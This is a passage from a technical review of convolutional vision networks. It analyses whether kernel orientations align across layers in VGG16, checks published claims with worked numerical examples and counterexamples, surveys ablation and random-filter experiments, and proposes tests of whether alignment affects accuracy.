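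The experiment shows that filters with similar orientations can come to share targets, but like-to-like wiring also requires the targets to share that orientation, which Tamura did not measure. These networks would be well suited to measuring it, because each second-layer filter connects to only 4 of the 64 first-layer filters, which provides the unconnected pairs that VGG16 lacks. Some similarity in preferred orientation would be inevitable, since a unit whose only inputs are vertical edge filters will usually prefer vertical edges. Spatial alignment would therefore be a fairer test. If second-layer kernels match the axes of their input filters better than the axes of filters in other streams, the match cannot come from an orientation common to the whole layer. It could still come from an orientation common to one stream, so a second comparison should swap the filters within each group of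 four.

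## What aligned and misaligned filters pass forward

Frija-Altarac explains alignment mechanically, arguing that an edge survives a series of gradient kernels only if the kernels' angles match. This is correct for long, straight edges and for kernels whose weights sum to zero. But short features lose much less at a mismatched kernel, and a kernel with a large positive sum passes edges at every angle. No one has proven, either, that networks learn aligned kernels because such kernels pass edges well. The smoothness of contours in photographs could produce the same alignment.

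### An edge after one filter and after two

In this example, the picture is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and the kernel has three rows of (−1 0 1). All rows of the picture are the same, so we only need to follow one. The picture continues unchanged beyond the six columns shown.

| Step | One row of the map |
|---|---|
| Picture | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| First kernel, then ReLU | 0 0 3 3 0 0 |
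| Same kernel again, before ReLU | 0 9 9 −9 −9 0 |
| Same kernel again, after ReLU | 0 9 9 0 0 0 |

The first kernel gives zero in the flat areas and leaves a thin ridge along the edge. The second kernel responds to the side of the ridge where the values rise, and a kernel with the opposite signs would respond just as strongly to the side where they fall. From the second layer on, kernels with opposite gradient directions therefore pass a ridge forward equally well, although a reversed first-layer kernel would not have responded to this edge.

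Suppose the second kernel has rows (1 1 1), (0 0 0), (−1 −1 −1), at 90° to the first. It subtracts the values below each position from those above. Along the ridge these are equal, so the response is zero except at the ends. If the bright area stops at the bottom of the picture, the response there reaches 4, compared with 9 for the aligned kernel. At the top end the response is negative, and ReLU sets it to zero.

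A gradient kernel at any other angle is a mixture of these two kernels. When it is rotated by δ from the first kernel, its largest response to the middle of the ridge is 9 |cos δ|, which is 7.8 at 30° and 4.5 at 60°.

### The cosine rule over several layers

The thesis extends this to a series of $N$ gradient filters. If the image structure has gradient angle $\theta_I$ and filter $i$ has angle $\theta_i$, the magnitude of the final map is

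$$\lVert I_N\rVert \propto \prod_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\theta_I-\theta_i).$$

From the second filter on, each cosine should be an absolute value, because a ridge has slopes in both directions. The losses multiply, so a moderate mismatch in every layer soon removes most of the signal:

| Angle between each filter and the structure | After one filter | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
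| 30° | 87% | 75% | 65% |
| 60° | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

The rule uses the angle between each filter and the structure in the image, not the angles between filters. Three filters that share an orientation 60° from that structure are perfectly aligned with each other, but they pass only an eighth of its signal. Aligned filters pass the full signal only from structure at their shared angle.

Two perpendicular filters can still pass some of the signal forward. Suppose the edge is diagonal and the first filter has a left-to-right gradient. The ridge it leaves is also diagonal, so the values change equally fast horizontally and vertically. A second filter with a vertical gradient then responds exactly as strongly as one with a horizontal gradient. For a single edge, the loss depends on the angle between the second filter and the ridge, so the thesis overstates its claim that right angles cause the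 greatest loss "independently of the input image". Over a whole image, the angle between the filters matters because the first filter mostly leaves structure close to its own angle.

Frija-Altarac tested the two-filter case on three patterns: a filled circle, a single bright pixel and random noise. The first gradient filter stayed fixed while the second rotated through 360°, with a ReLU after each. For all three patterns, the second filter passed the most when the angles matched and the least when they differed by 90°. The broken-bar patterns gave the same result. For the saddle, the minimum was at 45°, since rotating a saddle by 90° only reverses its signs.

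We can work out the single-pixel case exactly. The first filter and ReLU turn the pixel into a line of three pixels. The magnitude after the second filter is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{19\cos^2\delta + 6\sin^2\delta},$$

where δ is the angle between the two filters. At 90° this is still 56% of the maximum, whereas the cosine rule predicts zero. A line of three pixels consists largely of ends, which is where a perpendicular kernel responds. The cosine rule therefore applies best to channels whose maps contain long ridges and worst to those that respond in small, isolated spots.

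### Kernels with a positive sum

All the kernels so far have weights that sum to zero. A kernel with a positive sum also adds up the values beneath it, and this part of the response doesn't depend on the angle of the ridge. Consider two kernels that each combine nine equal weights with a gradient, applied to the same vertical ridge:

| Kernel | Gradient relative to the first filter | One row of the output |
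|---|---|---|
| (0 1 2), (0 1 2), (0 1 2) | aligned | 0 18 27 9 0 0 |
| (2 2 2), (1 1 1), (0 0 0) | 90° off | 0 9 18 18 9 0 |

Both rows add up to 54. The kernel misaligned by 90° produces a more blurred output, but the output's magnitude, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is only 15% lower than the aligned kernel's. Both kernels have a substantial gradient, with an antisymmetric share, β², of 0.4. For a pure gradient, the same mismatch would reduce the magnitude by 100%.

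This weakens the cosine rule most in the deep layers of VGG16, where most of the strongest kernels are symmetric. The sign of the sum also matters, because a negative sum lowers the response to ridges at every angle. Frija-Altarac plots the signed sum parts of the kernels in individual filters and finds that they usually average about zero. A typical filter therefore has some kernels that pass structure at all angles and others that suppress it. In those kernels, the sign of the sum can matter more than the angle of the gradient.

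### Spreading, steady shift and back-and-forth movement

Repeated filtering also moves activity across the map. Frija-Altarac and Toews distinguish three modes, which they call diffusion, translation and vibration. They introduce them with kernels of two weights. The rows below use three weights, to match the width of VGG16's kernels, and apply ReLU after every layer:

| Layer | Spreading: (1 1 1) every time | Steady shift: (−1 0 1) every time | Back and forth: (−1 0 1), then (1 0 −1), and so on |
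|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 2 3 2 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 3 6 7 6 3 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |

The sum kernel spreads the value equally to both sides. The gradient kernel produces a positive copy on one side and a negative copy on the other. ReLU removes the negative copy, leaving a single value that moves one cell per layer.

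In a network, a kernel whose positive weight is on the right moves values to the left, because each position takes its value from its right-hand neighbour. The thesis and the papers use the mathematical definition of convolution, which reverses the kernel first, so in their examples the same kernel moves values to the right.

Gradients that share an axis move a value steadily only if they all point the same way along it. Shukla and Toews model the gradients as independently pointing left or right. With 12 layers and equal chances of each direction, the value ends up where it started 23% of the time and moves in one direction throughout once in 2,048 times. The VGG16 histograms don't show polarity, so they are compatible with both outcomes.

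### How far the centre moves

To measure movement, Frija-Altarac tracked the centre of mass of the activity, meaning the average position weighted by activation. A single bright pixel passed ten times through a 3×3 kernel that mixed the sum with a left-to-right gradient. The most it could move was ten pixels. Frija-Altarac and Toews propose that the shift should be β (the square root of β²) times this maximum:

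| β² | Proposed rule | Measured with ReLU | Measured without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5.00 | 4.71 | 4.71 |
| 0.5 | 7.07 | 7.72 | 7.45 |
| 0.75 | 8.66 | 8.86 | 4.69 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With ReLU, the measured shifts are within about 10% of the rule. The abstracts of the thesis and the paper describe the speed as linearly related to β², the antisymmetric share of the kernel's energy. That linear relation would give shifts of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 pixels for the three mixed kernels, well below the measurements. The measurements are closer to a linear relation between the shift and β, or between the squared shift and β².

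For β² up to 0.4, the shift doesn't depend on ReLU. None of these kernels has a negative weight, so the map never contains anything for ReLU to remove. The distance moved in each layer is then simply

$$\frac{\text{right column} - \text{left column}}{\text{all nine weights}} = \sqrt{\tfrac23}\,\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}}.$$

At β² = 0.25 this is 0.471 pixels, which gives the measured 4.71 after ten layers.

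The last row without ReLU is zero because the measurement uses absolute values. Positive activity moves one way and negative activity moves the other, so the two movements cancel in the average and the activity spreads out without shifting its centre.

Kernel size also affects speed. A 2×2 kernel reaches full speed at β² = 0.5, because equal parts of sum and gradient leave positive weights on one side and zeros on the other. A 5×5 gradient kernel never reaches its nominal maximum of two pixels per layer, because its positive weights occupy two columns and their average position is only 1.62 pixels from the centre.

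### Do symmetric kernels leave the centre in place?

The thesis states as a theorem that filtering with a symmetric kernel, followed by ReLU, never moves the centre of mass. A row with two values disproves this. If the row has 1 at position 0 and 3 at position 1, its centre is 0.75. Filtering with (−1, 2, −1) produces −1, −1, 5 and −3 at positions −1 to 2. ReLU leaves only the 5, so the centre moves to 1.

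This also happens in two dimensions. If the same two values are neighbouring pixels and the kernel has rows (0 −1 0), (−1 4 −1), and (0 −1 0), the outputs after ReLU are 1 and 11, and the centre moves from 0.75 to 0.92.

The proof in the thesis finds the centre of mass for a single bright pixel and then adds pixels by linear superposition. But ReLU is not linear, and it acts after the contributions of neighbouring pixels have combined. Here the larger value suppresses the smaller one. The claim holds for symmetric kernels without negative weights, including the sum kernel. It fails in general for kernels with a positive centre and a negative surround, one of the common types that Babaiee and colleagues found in ConvNeXt.

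The corresponding claim is that antisymmetric kernels "generally" move the centre, with the saddle noted in the thesis as an exception. For larger patterns, however, the centre can move without anything having travelled. When Frija-Altarac filtered a circle with a radius of 19 pixels using a pure gradient, the centre jumped 18.83 pixels in the first layer, although a 3×3 kernel can carry a value only one pixel. The centre jumped because the circle's uniform interior gave zero, leaving only the rim on one side.

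Another problem in applying these results to trained networks is that the thesis extends them to many channels by superposition, but ReLU acts only after a filter has summed the outputs of all its kernels. In the edge example, the second kernel produced 0 9 9 −9 −9 0 before ReLU. If a kernel on another channel adds 9 everywhere, the total is 9 18 18 0 0 9, and ReLU removes nothing. The negative half of the response remains as a dip, so the response does not shift cleanly to one side.

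In 2025, Frija-Altarac and Toews compared the sum part of a kernel to a particle's rest energy and the gradient part to its momentum, so that β corresponds to speed as a fraction of the speed of light. In 2026, Shukla and Toews extended the comparison to the Schrödinger equation and the equations for the expansion of the universe, but described these links as mathematical analogies, not physical identities. The analogy explains little about networks. Up to β² = 0.4, the shifts follow from adding up columns of weights, and the resulting curve differs from the relativistic one, crossing it at β² = 1/3. The dependence on kernel size also has no counterpart in relativity. The 2025 paper is inconsistent about the physics as well. It begins with the correct relation, which adds the squares of rest energy and momentum, but later adds the two terms directly.

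### Could alignment enlarge the effective receptive field?

Pixels near the middle of a unit's receptive field usually have much more influence on the unit than those near the border, because many more paths through the layers connect them to it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure a pixel's influence by how much the unit's output changes when the pixel changes slightly. They call the part of the receptive field with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field.

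For $n$ layers of equal weights with kernels $k$ pixels wide, the influence approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

For 13 layers of 3×3 kernels without pooling, this is 2.9 pixels, although the full receptive field extends 13 pixels to each side. The effective field grows with the square root of depth and the full field grows in proportion to depth, so the effective field covers a smaller share of the full field as depth increases. Luo and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that included random weights and ReLU. The effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Subsampling enlarged it, while skip connections made it smaller.

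They also report that some deep networks start with a small effective receptive field that grows during training. Frija-Altarac suggests that aligned gradients cause this growth by carrying activity further across the map. The thesis's literature review states this as a finding, but its discussion presents it as a hypothesis and leaves testing to future work. The thesis does not measure effective receptive fields.

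The way influence spreads across layers counts against the simplest version of the idea. A kernel three pixels wide spreads influence the most when all its weight is in the outer columns, as in a gradient kernel. After $n$ such layers, the standard deviation of the spread is $\sqrt n$ pixels, or 3.6 for 13 layers, which is only 22% more than with equal weights. The spread still grows with the square root of depth because each layer is as likely to undo the previous step as to extend it.

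Faster growth requires consecutive layers to step in the same direction. If each step had a 75% chance of going the same way as the one before, the standard deviation after 13 layers would be 5.9 pixels. Different paths into the same unit would also have to lead in different directions, or the field would move sideways instead of widening. The alignment in VGG16 is only of axes, so it does not show that either condition holds.

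The evidence also comes from different architectures, since Luo and colleagues used ResNets in their training experiments and Frija-Altarac measured alignment between layers only in VGG16. In a ResNet, the effective field could grow simply because training strengthens the convolutions relative to the skip connections.

A direct test of whether consistent kernel directions enlarge effective receptive fields would be to measure the fields in a trained VGG16, rotate a random half of its kernels by 180°, and measure again. The rotation keeps each kernel's sum, strength and gradient axis but reverses its direction. If consistent directions enlarge the fields, the fields should shrink after the rotation. Because the rotation would also disturb the activity of every later layer, each layer should be rescaled to its original average activity before the second measurement. If the fields stay the same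 size, steady shifts would not explain their growth, though alignment could still matter for other reasons.

### Smooth contours as a reason for alignment

Networks also benefit from learning aligned kernels because edge segments in photographs often continue one another. *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs* (Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that the visual system exploits this pattern. People group separate line segments into a contour when the segments lie along a smooth curve. In the primary visual cortex, long-range connections between cells that prefer similar orientations extend mainly along the axis of that orientation. Sanguinetti and colleagues (2010) found that a model of these connections also describes how often edges at different positions and angles occur together in natural images.

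The model treats a contour as an arc. Starting at the origin and heading to the right, the position and direction after a distance $t$ are

$$x=\frac{\sin kt}{k}, \qquad y=\frac{1-\cos kt}{k}, \qquad \theta=kt,$$

where $k$ is the curvature, or one divided by the radius. A curve with a radius of 60 pixels turns by only 2° between the outer columns of a 3×3 kernel in the first layer of VGG16. In the last three convolutional layers, after four pooling steps, the same two cells are 32 pixels apart and the curve turns by 31°. If contours are the main cause, alignment should therefore be strongest in the early layers. The peaks in the last pairs of layers do not contradict this, since an axis shared by most filters could produce them.

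Bertoni and colleagues also trained a network of their own on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They added connections between the filters of the first layer, with the update

$$\tilde h = \tfrac12\,(h + K * h),$$

where $h$ is the layer's output after ReLU and $K$ contains a learned kernel for every pair of filters. They used Gabor fits to find each filter's orientation, and report that the strength of the learned connections came to depend on the orientations of the filters they joined. The resulting geometry resembled models of the connections in the visual cortex. Nothing in the architecture required this, so training on photographs was enough to produce it. The connections are "lateral" because they join filters of the same layer, but the formula is the same as for an ordinary convolution with a skip connection and no second ReLU. The result is therefore more relevant to wiring between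 layers than the name suggests.

Contours could also produce spatial alignment through training. In a channel that responds to vertical edges, long contours produce long vertical ridges, with values that change a lot across each ridge and very little along it. Training adjusts each part of a kernel according to how the corresponding pattern in its input affects the error. A top-to-bottom gradient gets almost no response from vertical ridges, so training does little to strengthen that part of the kernel. If training also shrinks unused weights, as weight decay does, whatever that part retains from the random starting values fades. The kernel's remaining gradient is aligned with the input, whether or not this helps preserve edges in the deeper layers.

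This would be the later-layer counterpart of Chowers and Weiss's finding that the sensitivity of first-layer filters follows the variance of small image patches. It also fits the cosine rule, because a perpendicular kernel loses the signal only when the ridges are long. Contours are unlikely to be the only cause, since units that detect circles and other closed shapes also need gradient-aligned kernels.

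Filters whose weights and responses disagree could show whether kernels adapt to their input in this way. Filter B, from the example with channels V and H, has a dominant orientation of 90° but responds to vertical edges, so its map contains vertical ridges. Later kernels that take input from a filter like B should have gradient angles near 0° or 180° if they adapt to the maps they receive, and near 90° or −90° if they match the earlier filter's weights for some other reason. To test this on VGG16, one would pass photographs through the network, measure the variance of the horizontal and vertical gradient patterns in each channel, and find the axis along which the map varies most. The test needs only the channels where this axis differs clearly from the filter's dominant orientation.

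## Testing whether oriented wiring matters for accuracy

Kernels could align with their inputs without improving the network's accuracy. If alignment only follows from the long contours in photographs, for example, breaking it might not reduce accuracy. No published experiment seems to have broken the alignment in a trained network and measured the effect. The closest experiments limit the patterns that kernels can contain, remove oriented units, or leave the spatial filters random. They show that oriented kernels are useful, but not that the kernels have to match their inputs.

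### Training with some of the nine patterns

Frija-Altarac trained VGG16 and a small residual network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Each kernel was a weighted sum of some of the nine cosine patterns, and training set the weights. The validation accuracies were:

| Patterns available | VGG16 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 32.5% | 43.0% |
| Sum and two gradients | 66.6% | 62.8% |
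| The same plus the saddle | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| The same plus the two bars | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| The same plus the two broken bars | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| All nine | 73.0% | 68.1% |
| All except the sum | 65.7% | – |
| All except the sum and gradients | 53.5% | – |
| Checkerboard only | 2.7% | – |

Sum kernels do not distinguish vertical from horizontal edges. Adding directional kernels to them raises VGG16's accuracy from 32.5% to 66.6%, which is good evidence that directional kernels help. After the gradient kernels, the bar kernels add the most accuracy, at 3.4 percentage points, although they do not show up in the alignment histograms.

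VGG16 keeps 91% of its accuracy with only three patterns, the sum and the gradients, and 73% with only the other six. The two sets can largely replace each other, so neither percentage is a share of the total. The thesis describes the sum and gradients as "accounting for" more than 90% of performance, but this does not mean that the other patterns contribute less than 10%.

Results from the networks with missing patterns also limit how necessary each kind of wiring can be. Without the gradients, no kernel has a gradient angle, so spatial alignment as measured in VGG16 cannot exist, though bars can still match the axis of their input. Without the sum, the nine weights of every kernel add up to zero, so no input channel can have a larger total weight than another. This rules out the simplest form of like-to-like weighting, yet the network still reaches 65.7%. A subtler form remains possible,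 because a kernel whose weights add up to zero can still excite along a line and inhibit beside it, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 do.

For ImageNet, Frija-Altarac took trained VGG16 and ResNet50 networks, deleted all but the lowest patterns from their 3×3 kernels and fine-tuned the remaining coefficients for eight epochs (passes through the training images). Accuracy fell sharply after the deletion, and most of the recovery came in the first epoch. With only the sum and gradients left, both networks ended above 92% of their original accuracy, which for a network that starts at 70% means a loss of less than 5.6 percentage points.

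The thesis gives 92% for ResNet50 and 94% for VGG16, but a figure caption in the paper by Frija-Altarac and Toews gives 94% for ResNet and 92% for VGG16. The paper's main text states only that both exceed 92%. One of the two sources must have swapped the networks, and rerunning the released code would be the simplest way to find out which.

Neither experiment tests whether alignment is necessary. Deleting the other six patterns doesn't change the gradients, so the ImageNet networks began fine-tuning with their original alignment. The CIFAR-100 networks started from random weights, but training could have aligned their gradients. The results show that gradients and sums are enough for most of the accuracy, but not whether their arrangement across layers matters. Calculating the alignment index $S$ for the three-pattern networks would at least show whether they are aligned.

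### Removing oriented units

Jumpei Ukita tested more directly whether oriented units matter in *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (2018). According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), Ukita found that removing strongly orientation-selective units reduced accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones.

This differs from the result for class-selective channels, which respond mainly to one category of image. Morcos and colleagues found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) that removing these channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The two findings are compatible because a filter can be highly selective for orientation and barely selective for class. For example, a first-layer filter for vertical edges responds to buildings, trees and furniture.

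Removing a unit also removes all of its connections, aligned or not, so Ukita's result supports the importance of oriented features but is little evidence about spatial alignment or like-to-like weighting. If a vertical edge detector matters, removing it will lower accuracy even if later layers combine its output with other features at random.

Differences in activity can also distort such comparisons, because a strongly selective unit may be more active than a weakly selective one. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found that in networks including VGG16 and ResNet101, selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage from removing units better than selectivity alone. Overall accuracy can also hide damage. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing any single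 unit left overall accuracy almost unchanged but substantially reduced accuracy for particular classes.

Tamura's networks with 32 first-layer streams provide some indirect evidence on whether grouping filters by orientation affects accuracy. Across 16 networks, accuracy was higher where the two filters in each stream were more alike in how selective they were for orientation (the typical difference correlated with accuracy at −0.51). The correlation for differences in preferred orientation was similar, at −0.42, but not statistically significant. With 16 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and these networks' accuracies differed by little more than one percentage point. Grouping filters with the same preferred orientation could therefore still have a modest benefit.

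### Random spatial filters

If a network performed well with random spatial filters, its kernels might seem not to need any particular orientation. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, left all spatial convolutions at their random starting values and trained everything else, including the 1×1 convolutions. The cost depended on the architecture:

| Networks | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on ImageNet |
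|---|---|---|
| With 1×1 convolutions after the spatial ones, such as ResNet-50 | 1.6 to 1.9 points | 3.2 to 8.2 points |
| Without them, such as ResNet-18 | at least 16 points | 35.3 points (ResNet-18) |

Gavrikov and Keuper attribute the difference to the 1×1 layers, which can combine random filters into new ones. Suppose two random kernels act on the same channel and have gradient vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1), at 63° and −27°. A 1×1 layer with weights of 1 and 2 combines them into a kernel with the gradient (5, 0), at 0°. Different weights can produce any other angle. In a real ResNet-50, normalisation and ReLU come between the two layers, so the combination is only approximate.

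The small losses in these networks are therefore not evidence against spatial alignment, since training could have rebuilt it in the 1×1 layers. The large loss in ResNet-18 isn't evidence for it either, because freezing a 3×3 layer fixes both the pattern within each kernel and the strength of every connection. The layer then can't learn most useful features, including alignment and like-to-like weighting.

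Gavrikov and Keuper studied the effect without a ReLU between the random filters and the learned 1×1 layer that combines them. They replaced each spatial convolution in a 20-layer ResNet with these two layers. The expansion factor $E$ is the number of random filters for each output channel. At $E = 128$, the networks with random filters slightly outperformed the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 (91.9% against 91.6%) and CIFAR-100 (61.3% against 60.8%). They did not outperform the ordinary network on ImageNet, where the experiment used an 18-layer network.

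At that size, the random filters impose no real restriction. A filter with 16 input channels has 16 × 9 = 144 weights. With 16 output channels and $E = 9$, there are 144 random filters, which are almost certainly linearly independent, so the 1×1 layer can combine them into any filter. Nine per channel are enough whenever a layer has as many outputs as inputs, although Gavrikov and Keuper describe the range of possible filters as matching the ordinary network's only with infinitely many combinations. Raising $E$ above nine changes only how easily training finds each filter. Measuring $S$ on the combined kernels at several values of $E$ would show whether alignment appears once the network can produce it.

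One of their results bears on the shared axes of deep layers. In the last layer of the ordinary network, the kernels settled into a few repeated patterns. The combined kernels in the random-filter networks stayed more varied, yet accuracy was no worse. This suggests that good accuracy doesn't require repetition in the last layer, at least in small networks on CIFAR-10. Gavrikov and Keuper measured how varied the patterns were, not their angles, so the result doesn't show whether those layers had a shared axis.

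### Fixed filters with learned mixing

In *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) separated spatial patterns from channel mixing more completely. They pooled all the kernels in each layer of a simplified VGG-11 and calculated the main patterns of variation. From the second layer on, these patterns were much the same across layers, kernel sizes and datasets, and even after training on random labels.

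Guth and Ménard then built a network that applies ten fixed filters to every channel: the five main patterns and their negatives. ReLU and normalisation follow, and a learned 1×1 layer combines the results. This network recovered "most of the network performance", though they give no accuracy figures. Its 1×1 layer has ten learned weights for each pair of input and output channels, compared with nine in an ordinary 3×3 layer, so fixing the filters doesn't reduce the number of learned weights.

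A fixed set of filters can produce both kinds of oriented wiring. If one of the ten filters is a left-to-right gradient and another is a top-to-bottom gradient, the 1×1 layer can align a unit with a vertical-edge channel by using only the version of that channel filtered by the left-to-right gradient. The 1×1 layer also sets how much weight each channel receives, so it can produce like-to-like weighting. The experiment therefore shows only that the network doesn't need to learn the filter patterns.

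For the same reason, the patterns' consistency across layers is not evidence for or against alignment. In the example with channels V and H, swapping filter A's two kernels would turn perfect alignment into perfect misalignment, but a pooled analysis would give the same result either way. The mixing seems to hold more of what a network learns about particular images. Guth and Ménard compared networks trained on true and random labels and found that the spatial patterns were nearly the same, but the similarity between the channel weights was only about 0.2.

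*Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex* (Passi, Kazemian and Bonner, 2024) also combined predefined filters with learned mixing. Its network used wavelets, which are small wave patterns, and predicted human visual cortex responses to natural scenes as well as a conventional trained network did. The study did not evaluate the network by classification accuracy. The result supports the idea that useful visual features don't require learned spatial filters, but it doesn't show how the learned mixing uses the wavelets' orientations.

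### Breaking alignment in a trained network

A direct test would change the gradient angles in a trained VGG16 and keep everything else about each kernel. Let $G_x$ and $G_y$ be the horizontal and vertical gradient patterns before division by √6. To replace a kernel's gradient $(g_x, g_y)$ with another of the same length, $(g'_x, g'_y)$, compute

$$K' = K + \frac{g'_x-g_x}{\sqrt6}\,G_x + \frac{g'_y-g_y}{\sqrt6}\,G_y.$$

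Turning a kernel's gradient preserves the kernel's norm, sum, gradient share and β². For example, turning the gradient of the kernel with rows (1, 2, 3), (0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 1) by 90° gives the kernel with rows (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1). In both kernels, the weights add up to 9 and their squares add up to 21.

Any large change to the weights will probably reduce accuracy, so the test needs a control that changes them equally but keeps the alignment. Half turns provide one, because they keep each gradient's axis. Turning a gradient of length $|g|$ by 90° changes the kernel by a squared distance of $2|g|^2$, and turning it by 180° changes it by $4|g|^2$. Turning half of the gradients by 180° therefore changes a layer as much, on average, as turning all of them by 90°:

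| Change to the gradients in one layer | Alignment with the previous layer | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a random half by 180° | stays at $S$ | $2\lvert g\rvert^2$ |
| Turn each by a random angle | falls to about 0 | $2\lvert g\rvert^2$ |
| Turn each by 90°, clockwise or counterclockwise at random | becomes $-S$ | $2\lvert g\rvert^2$ |

Choosing clockwise or counterclockwise at random scrambles the gradient directions as much as the half turns do, so the first and last versions differ only in the axes. Filter A is a useful check on the code because its best response to a full vertical or horizontal edge should stay at 3 after half turns and fall to 0 after quarter turns.

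Quarter turns also rotate the filters' dominant orientations, which affects their alignment with the next layer. Turning every layer from 2 to 13 would break only the alignment between layers 1 and 2, because both layers in each later pair would turn together. Turning only the even-numbered layers breaks the alignment in all twelve pairs.

In the last layers, where most filters share an axis, a quarter turn also changes that axis from mostly vertical to mostly horizontal, so a loss of accuracy could come from either change. Randomly reassigning the gradient angles among the kernels of each filter avoids this problem because it keeps the filter's set of angles and changes only which input channel each angle is paired with. $S$ then falls to about its shuffled average. If a filter's gradients mostly point the same way, reassignment changes the weights by less than $2|g|^2$, so the control for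 reassignment needs fewer half turns.

The full procedure is:

1. Find the pairs of layers in which $S$ is clearly above its shuffled average. In the other pairs there is no specific matching to break.
2. Make at least 20 randomly changed copies of the network for each version, and recalculate $S$ to confirm the change.
3. Restore each channel's original mean and spread before ReLU, using a few thousand training photographs. One multiplier and one constant per filter are enough. The multiplier changes the filter's norm but leaves its angles, β² and the relative strengths of its kernels alone.
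4. Measure overall and per-class accuracy before retraining. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points at 70% accuracy. With 50 images for each class, the standard error for a single class is about 6.5 points, so small differences in one class mean little.
5. Retrain every copy, along with an unchanged network, for the same number of epochs. Frija-Altarac's fine-tuning settings (a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 256 images) are a reasonable start. Do this once with all weights free and once with the gradient axes fixed, so that gradients can grow, shrink or reverse but not turn.
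6. Repeat everything on several independently trained networks.

If quarter turns and half turns reduce accuracy equally, alignment has no measurable benefit beyond that of the gradients. If quarter turns do more damage at first but the network recovers with its axes fixed, the trained weights depend on alignment, but the task doesn't require it. The strongest evidence that alignment helps would be an accuracy gap that remains when the axes are fixed and closes when the axes are free, with $S$ rising again as accuracy recovers.

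### Testing like-to-like weighting separately

The same approach works for like-to-like weighting if we change the sums and keep the gradients fixed. We choose two kernels in one filter whose input channels have preferred orientations about 90° apart, and exchange their sum coefficients. If the coefficients are $s_1$ and $s_2$, we add $(s_2 - s_1)/3$ to every weight of the first kernel and subtract it from every weight of the second. The gradient angles and the norm of the filter stay the same, but the β² of each kernel changes.

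The control exchanges the sums of kernels whose input channels prefer orientations within 15° of each other. The pairs should have the same differences between $s_1$ and $s_2$ as those in the main test, and their channels should have similar average activity. If the exchanges in the main test reduce accuracy more than those in the control, the network depends on which orientations receive more positive weight.

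Both tests begin with a trained network, so they can't show whether oriented wiring helps a network learn. To test this for spatial alignment, one could copy only the gradient axes from a trained VGG16 into new networks with otherwise random weights, and hold those axes fixed during training. Half of the networks would have each axis in its original place, and the other half would have the axes rearranged within each filter. Both groups would have the same number of trainable weights and the same mix of angles, so a consistent difference in final accuracy would have to come from where the axes are.
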